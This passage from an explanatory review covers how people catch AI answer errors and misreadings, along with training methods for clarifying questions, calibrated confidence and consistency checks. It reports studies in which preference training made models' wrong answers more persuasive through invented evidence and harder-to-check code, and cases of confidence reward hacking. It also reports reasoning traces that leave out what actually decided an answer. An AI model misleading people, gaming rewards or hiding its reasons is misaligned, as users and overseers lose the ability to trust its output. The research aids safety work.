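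Sources help most when people read them, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. All the sources were genuine and relevant, which is not true of every chatbot's links.

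Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the wrong answer in 69.7% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself, even though the explanations were under 180 words and required no specialist knowledge. They agreed in 83.3% of cases when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so other features of those questions could explain part of the difference.

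### Wrong answers that persuade

Training a model on human preferences, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), might make its errors harder to see, because it rewards answers that look right to people as well as answers that are right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models, one for questions about long texts and the other for programming. They recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers the models gave before and after this training.

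Readers had three minutes to choose between two possible answers to a question, with the text and the model's argument in front of them. Programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
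|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Arguments that people had judged convincing in a similar task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Replies like those that chatbot users prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were more convincing but not noticeably more accurate. Reduced effort by the judges does not explain this, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The judges' comments suggest why the wrong answers had become more convincing. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but some of the earlier evidence was irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model produced plausible figures for the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and one reader cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming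 model wrote code that was harder to follow and had fewer of the obvious faults that programmers look for first.

The time limit probably contributed to the readers' results. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need more than ten minutes to read, so the readers had to rely on the model's argument and a quick search. For the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train on, so they rewarded passing two simple tests, an approximation of how their programmers checked code. The programming result is therefore not strictly about human preferences.

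The experiment used small, old models and does not show how large this effect is in today's chatbots, which have had much more training on tasks that a program can check. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This approach is harder to use for advice, because no program can decide whether a reply meets the user's needs. Later papers citing the study have looked for other changes to training. Judging by their titles, *RLHS* (2025) uses simulated hindsight, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses debate.

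### Checking an answer against the request

Most of the errors in these experiments were factual, and to catch a factual error, a reader has to know the fact already or look it up. A reader can catch a misreading by comparing the answer with the request. For example, someone who asked for a vegetarian recipe can notice that the answer includes chicken without knowing anything about cooking. Misreadings should therefore be easier to catch, at least when the user stated what they wanted.

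*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error in a small pilot study. Each of 21 people judged one sound answer, one that contradicted a source and one that broke a requirement stated in the task. The last counts as a misreading here because it answers the task as if the requirement were absent. Six people identified the broken requirement and only one identified the factual error. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few people it could be due to chance. More strikingly, 15 of the 21 missed the broken requirement, which they could have found by rereading the task.

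### After a clarifying question

Zheng and colleagues used only broken requirements in their main experiment because hardly anyone had caught the factual errors. They wanted to know what happens when an assistant asks clarifying questions before it answers. Asking can prevent a misreading by getting missing information from the user, but it might also convince users that the assistant has understood more than it has.

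The 180 participants each worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds, renting a flat, planning a night in New York or arranging a dinner for friends. Every decision had three parts, and each part had one fixed requirement and one preference left open. For example, a participant choosing a smart lock needed it installed within a week, but could either install it herself or have someone else do it.

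Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before they saw a recommendation, and the other half saw one straight away. Each participant saw three recommendations, of which one was sound and the other two each broke one requirement. Each recommendation was about 200 words long, with a paragraph for each part of the decision. The faulty paragraph still respected any preference the participant had given. For example, if a participant wanted to install the lock herself, the assistant recommended one that she could install but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen next to the recommendation.

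Participants who had answered questions rated the assistant's understanding of their requirements and preferences at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 in the other group. They were also more satisfied and felt less need to double-check (5.1 against 5.7), although they did not report significantly more trust in the assistant. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. The researchers estimated the reduction at 23%, using a statistical model that limits the influence of a few very slow readers.

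They accepted 76% of the sound recommendations without changes, compared with 61% in the other group, but they also accepted more of the faulty ones. The table shows how participants handled the faulty recommendations.

| Condition | Accepted without changes | Named the fault in a request | Later said they had noticed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 39% | 38% | 50% |
| Two questions | 52% | 30% | 40% |
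| Fault in a part the assistant had asked about | 60% | 23% | 37% |
| Fault in the other part | 43% | 37% | 43% |

The questions made people more likely to accept both sound and faulty recommendations. Participants accepted sound recommendations more often than faulty ones by 24 percentage points with questions and 22 without, so the two groups were about equally good at telling them apart.

Some of the extra acceptance after questions arose because the assistant had learned people's preferences, not because participants missed a fault. Participants who were asked questions requested changes to correct a wrong guess about their preferences on 11% of all the recommendations they saw, compared with 19% in the group without questions. On the direct measures of detection, they also named the fault and said they had noticed it less often, but neither difference was statistically significant.

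The location of the fault had a clearer effect. Participants who had answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in a part the assistant had asked about, but only 43% when the fault was elsewhere, close to the 39% in the group without questions. They also named the fault less often when it was in a part the assistant had asked about (23%, compared with 37% when it was elsewhere). Both differences were statistically significant.

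Zheng and colleagues suggest that a participant who had discussed installation with the assistant, and saw it follow her choice, may have regarded installation as settled. She had what Clark and Schaefer would call good evidence that the assistant had understood her preference, and she may have taken it as evidence that the assistant had understood the deadline too. Another possible explanation is that she read a paragraph more closely when it didn't suit her. The paragraphs about parts the assistant had asked about matched her own choice, while the remaining paragraph followed a preference picked at random. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

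In 24% of the cases where participants later said they had noticed the specific problem, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged. They gave these reports after the researchers had explained the fault, so some may have been mistaken about what they had noticed.

These results don't mean that assistants should stop asking questions. The researchers gave both groups the same number of faulty recommendations, but outside an experiment, clarifying questions should reduce that number. By the figures in the table, if questions made faults a quarter less common, people would accept the same number of faulty recommendations with or without questions, since 39 is three quarters of 52. If questions prevented more faults than that, users would be better off with them even though they checked less. The experiment didn't measure how many faults real assistants avoid by asking, which will depend on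 whether they ask about the right things.

The participants were also working from someone else's requirements. A person whose own lock has broken is more likely to remember that she needs a new one this week, and has more to lose if it arrives late. But real users often leave requirements unstated, and they don't usually have a list of them next to the reply.

### Experts and successful detection

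These experiments provide little evidence on whether specialist knowledge helps readers notice factual errors. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on questions about each topic. For GPT-3.5's answers, those who expected to get more than half right had a discrimination of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, and the difference was not significant. But these were members of the public rating their own knowledge, and a doctor or physicist might do much better in her own field. When participants overruled the model on the multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

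People's accounts of their own checking may also be unreliable. In the clarifying-question experiment, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they use AI. But even in the group without questions, participants named the fault in only 38% of faulty recommendations.

Wen and colleagues' judges were closer to experts, but they still accepted more wrong answers after the training. The study had no novices for comparison, so it can't show whether experience helped. Experts may also lose part of their advantage if they have only a few minutes to judge an answer that would take much longer to check.

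Wen and colleagues' programmers detected errors best in these experiments, accepting about 30% of the wrong programs that the model wrote before its preference training. They wrote small tests and ran the code, and a wrong program typically failed the first test. The readers also easily caught some wrong answers from before the training, for instance when an argument began by defending one answer and ended by defending another. Zhou and colleagues' participants caught errors reliably only in easy additions and in anagrams, where anyone can check the result.

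In most of these cases, people could quickly check the answer without relying on how convincing it sounded. But such checks can become less useful. After the training, wrong programs could pass every test the programmer wrote, usually three to five, even when they failed most of the longer set of tests that came with the problem.

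## Attempts to give users better signals

Developers can train a model to ask when a request is unclear or to say how sure it is, and they can check its answers outside the conversation. Each method gives users a new cue, but the cue is useful only if it differs when the model has misunderstood. A chatbot may seem careful if it asks a question before every answer or ends every answer with "I may be mistaken", but users can't tell from this which replies are based on a misunderstanding.

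### Training models to ask

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom ask for clarification when wording is ambiguous. When they do ask, they have often already acted and want to check that they did the right thing. Checking afterwards works for small steps, but a chatbot may deliver a whole report before the user can object. Models rarely ask either, and *Let Me Clarify* (2026) still describes clarifying questions from models as scarce in practice.

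One likely reason is that the usual training scores a single reply, and a question looks less helpful than a full answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, scored each reply by where the conversation went next:

1. The model in training writes a possible reply, which may be a question or a finished piece of work.
2. A second model plays the user. It has a hidden goal, such as a particular article, and continues the conversation for a few turns.
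3. The researchers' software scores the whole conversation as task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity. Length is the number of tokens, λ sets the penalty for it, and another model rates the interactivity.
4. The average score over the simulated continuations becomes the reward for the original reply, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

Training can therefore reward a model for asking a question that leads to a better answer. In one example, a user wanted a program to split a text file into words. The original model's program also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. The trained model first asked how the user wanted to split the text and handle errors, and its final program passed every test.

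The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and compared it with the same model only instructed to ask questions. Training raised the share of problems solved from 11.0% to 13.0% in coding and from 12.5% to 16.5% in mathematics. The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is a relative figure averaged over three tasks. In a study with 201 people, those who wrote documents with the trained model were more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those who used the original. But participants judged their own documents, so the study doesn't show how many of the model's misreadings they missed. One participant complained that the trained model had asked for information it already had.

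Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also rewarded the question itself. Their method, CIGAsk, measures how much the user's reply helps a fixed copy of the model to predict the right answer:

gain = log *P*(right answer | with the user's reply) − log *P*(right answer | without it)

If the reply raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.6, for instance, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. Under a second reward, the model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking or for asking about a clear one.

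Whether a clarifying question helps depends on what it asks. In one example, a user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table gave figures for two years. A model that had only been told it could ask for clarification wrote "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly. On 1,952 questions of this kind, the trained model scored 0.795 for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.581 for a model given ordinary fine-tuning.

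Without training, a model can ask for clarification more often when it doesn't need it than when it does. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested ambiguous references in dialogue. Before training, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that didn't need one and only 26.1% of those that did. After training, it asked in every ambiguous case and no others, though in one run with a different training method, the model stopped after one question when it needed two or three.

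The last column of the table shows how much users can learn when a model answers without asking a clarifying question. It is calculated for a case where one request in five is ambiguous, so a model whose questions were unrelated to ambiguity would score 20%.

| Model | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Direct answers that were to ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% | 18% |
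| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, told it could ask | 32.9% | 41.0% | 22% |
| CIGAsk, trained from Qwen2.5-7B | 87.3% | 26.0% | 4% |
| *When to Ask, When to Answer*, untrained | 26.1% | 51.9% | 28% |
| *When to Ask, When to Answer*, trained | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Each successive pair of rows comes from a different test, so only the models within a pair are directly comparable. GPT-4o asked clarifying questions so rarely that a direct answer was almost no evidence that the request was clear. A direct answer from CIGAsk was much better evidence, but users would have to answer more questions. Only 16% of the requests in its test were ambiguous, so it would ask about 36 questions per 100 requests, 22 of them unnecessary.

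In training and in most of these tests, another model played the user, with a precise goal and ready answers. Real users may not know exactly what they want, or may answer carelessly. They may also take a good question as proof that the model has understood the rest of the request, as happened in the clarifying-question experiment with faulty recommendations.

### Training models to state doubt or decline

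Training on tasks with checkable answers usually treats "I don't know" as a failure, so a guess can only help. A different scoring rule can make declining worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.8, for example, a wrong answer costs 4 points, and guessing pays only above 80% confidence. As *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains, a fixed penalty fixes one such threshold, although a person planning a pub quiz and a person checking a drug dose would want different ones.

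Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first told the model how confident it had to be to answer, and varied this threshold during training. The threshold had little effect, and the model declined too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. They then had the model state a confidence *c* with each answer, and gave it 2*c* − *c*² points if the answer was right and −*c*² if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is 2*cq* − *c*², which is highest when *c* equals *q*. The expected reward is then *q*², so being right more often also increases it. Users can choose a threshold afterwards and ignore any answer whose stated confidence is below it.

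A small model trained only on mathematics gave confidence estimates on factual questions that were about as well calibrated as those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it answered far fewer of the questions correctly.

The scoring rule has to reward correct answers as well as calibration. A model scored only on calibration can get full marks by giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Their experiments showed that it can happen on practical datasets, though only on some of the questions. Scoring rules designed to prevent it, which also reward correct answers, were resistant.

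The quality of stated confidence varies widely among recent commercial models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 private multiple-choice questions and measured the average squared difference between confidence and result, known as the Brier score. Lower is better, and random guessing at 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 and the one human tester scored 0.105, but five models did worse than random guessing.

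The near tie with the human overstates how well the models' confidence tracked whether their answers were right, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The human answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%. Stating a different confidence for each question therefore improved the human's score by about 0.10 and Gemini's by 0.04. The human's confidence was a better guide than Gemini's to which answers were right, though one volunteer with a minute per question can't represent people in general.

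*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, when tested on answering questions from documents, gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% to 100%, so a user who checked only low-confidence answers would have checked almost none. Its confidence in that range averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of those answers were right. On the narrower task of judging other texts, *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the newer generation of models stated confidence that matched its verdicts better than the older generation's did.

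A model that declines more questions may also give fewer right answers, as the scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, show. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got about 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. By the same calculation, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered 37%. Per 100 questions, Carbon gave about 17 fewer wrong answers than Fable but also nine fewer right ones. Someone checking a drug dose would probably still prefer Carbon, though Fable might be the better choice for collecting quiz ideas.

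The site also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score implies that it answered no more than about half the questions correctly. In an earlier table from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Even a model that knows very little can reach a rate that low by declining nearly every question it can't answer.

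These tests mostly use questions with one clear meaning. Training could teach a model to doubt its interpretation too, because an answer to the wrong question also loses points. But the model can learn this only from requests that are easy to misread, and few sets of mathematics problems contain many of those.

### Asking again and comparing the answers

Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the replies. If the replies contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. If a model misreads a request 20% of the time, independently on each attempt, it will misread all three of three attempts less than 1% of the time. But if the model consistently misreads the request, it may give the same wrong answer every time.

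Of the 48 models that gave at least one wrong answer in ten attempts at the car wash test, 33 wrongly told the user to walk every time. Comparing each model's answers would therefore have exposed errors in only the other 15. All the attempts used the same wording, and varying it might have exposed more.

*Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about images, using two wordings of each yes-or-no question and swapping the labels on the answers. Of the model's 18 wrong answers, 12 stayed the same throughout, so checking for changed answers would have caught a third of the errors. Another 72 answers were right and never changed, so one in seven of the model's stable answers was wrong.

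Other checks can catch some errors that repetition misses. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) tested models that read charts. Consistency alone had a discrimination score of 0.788, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and adding a second kind of check raised the score to 0.906.

### Having the model restate the request

A restatement of the request, such as "You want the customers sorted by date of last order, newest first", lets the user correct a misreading before the model acts on it. In Clark and Schaefer's terms it is a demonstration, because its content depends on how the model interpreted the request. *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) describes an earlier design for people who analyse data in spreadsheets, in which the system translates its program back into a plain sentence telling the user what it will do. Because this sentence is derived from the program,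 it is less likely than a paraphrase of the request to differ from what the system does.

The restatement must add something for the user to check, though. A common failure in training CIGAsk was that the model repeated the request as a statement instead of asking a question, which left the simulated user with nothing to correct. If someone asks for "the best-selling products" and the model replies that she wants the best-selling products, it is still unclear whether that means units or revenue.

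A model may also restate a requirement correctly in one sentence and then fail to follow it, since following it may mean applying it at every step of a long task. Potemkins show a similar gap between explaining a concept and using it. In the basket experiment, GPT-5.2 sometimes repeated a description and still chose the wrong basket, and in some replies to impossible requests the model pointed out the impossibility and then carried on with the task.

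A model may also follow a requirement at first and drop it later. One developer in Sato's study told a coding assistant to store amounts of money as whole numbers. The assistant dropped the rule, followed it again after the developer repeated it in capitals, and dropped it once more when it later regenerated the code. Sato then tested whether regenerating a program is enough to make a model drop such a rule. He gave Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 a similar rule, then an unrelated request, and then asked for the whole program. The models kept the rule in all 15 trials with a usable result, and in all eight where the second request was to reorganise the code. But the programs were only 40 to 100 lines long, and 15 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 18%.

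The evidence on restatement consists mainly of individual cases and related designs. None of it measures how often users catch misreadings by reading a restatement, so it does not show how much the method helps.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many chatbots now show some of the reasoning they write before an answer, which could reveal a misreading that isn't visible in the answer itself. If the reasoning about the car wash discusses only how tiring a 50-metre walk is, a careful reader can notice that it never mentions the car. *TuringSpace* used written reasoning in this way, but it started from known right answers and looked for the errors, whereas a user would have to find an error in pages of plausible text without knowing the right answer.

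The reasoning can also leave out what decided the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning might also fail to mention a stray phrase that changed how the model interpreted a request. These are old models, and the study tested hints rather than misreadings, so the figures don't show how often the reasoning of today's models would fail to reveal a misreading.

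Doubt expressed in a model's reasoning is not a reliable sign of error either. DeepSeek-R1, for example, doubted a correct decoding because it did not look like English. Schneier and Sanders warn that a model asked to double-check its work can produce a plausible explanation for an absurd answer. A misreading in the reasoning is good evidence that the model misunderstood, but reasoning that looks sound is much weaker evidence that it understood.

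### What users can do themselves

Sato collected 18 public accounts by people whose AI tools had produced something other than what they wanted, mostly while they were building software. When a repair worked at once, the user had usually stated a condition that the result could be checked against. The founder of a design software company made six written requests without getting the screen he wanted, then attached a sketch of the layout and got it within two more. Another user asked for a test along with each fix. A third, who could not code, kept sending back error messages, which showed that something had failed but not what success would look like.

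Skilled users also ran out of new things to say. In one development manager's log, nine consecutive messages dealt with a selection that kept disappearing from a list. Only one added information about the problem, and several of the others just reported that it was still there. In 8 of the 13 accounts of writing code, problems continued after a correction; for example, fixed errors came back or a repair broke something else.

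Some users could not use the help they had. One received code reviews from developer friends. She passed on their advice about descriptive names to the tool, which followed it, but she did not know what to do about a comment on how the code handled styling. Another could not read the generated code well enough to tell what was wrong.

We can't tell from these accounts how common such problems are. People chose what to publish and often wrote from memory, and Sato coded almost all of the accounts himself, knowing how each repair had turned out. The finding about checkable conditions also rests mainly on four contrasting cases, though it is consistent with the experiments on readers, who caught errors best when they could test the result. A user who has the model write the test should read it first, because a model that has misread the request may write a test that fits its misreading.

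Another approach is to teach people how models fail, but the evidence for it is indirect. When Dreyfuss and Raux called their AI system a black box instead of giving it a human name, more participants learned where to use it. But those participants had seen the results of 60 problems, far more feedback than most users get. Lessons about one model's weaknesses can also be wrong for the next model. A habit of rereading the request beside each answer would not become outdated in the same way, but it takes time.

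### Changing the errors or changing the checks

Schneier and Sanders see two broad ways to deal with the strangeness of AI mistakes. One is to make models' mistakes more like people's, for instance by penalising mistakes more heavily in training when people find them harder to understand. Zhou and colleagues' proposal to train for difficulty concordance also takes this approach. The other is to build checks designed for the mistakes machines make.

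If concordance between model errors and human difficulty were higher, people could keep their existing habits and stop checking the easy answers. But developers can raise concordance in two ways. They can remove errors on easy questions, which helps everyone, or they can make the model fail more of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the word puzzles that all three people had failed to solve, and users would gain nothing if it lost that ability to look more predictable. Developers would also need to know what people find hard, which differs between an accountant and a ten-year-old.

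Making individual mistakes look more human is riskier. Parents trusted the chatbot Dewey more after misreadings that a person might make than after stranger ones, although the answers were just as useless. Penalizing baffling mistakes might leave the plausible ones, which readers are less likely to notice. Wen and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect this, because training on what people found convincing made wrong answers more persuasive without making the model noticeably more accurate.

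Checks suited to machines can work without anyone predicting where a model will fail. Hospitals use similar checks on people when staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterwards, however confident the surgeon is. Software can run tests on every program a model writes, repeat a question to the model twenty times, or keep a record of what the user has agreed to, like the ledger that Chen and colleagues added to their assistants.

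These checks also have drawbacks. Repeated questions take time and computing power, and too many false alarms teach people to ignore them. Errors that a model makes consistently can pass unnoticed, and a fixed set of tests can miss problems its author didn't think of. A check also has to compare the result with what the user wanted. Software can confirm that a list of customers is in alphabetical order, but it can't detect that the user wanted them sorted by date unless the user has said so.
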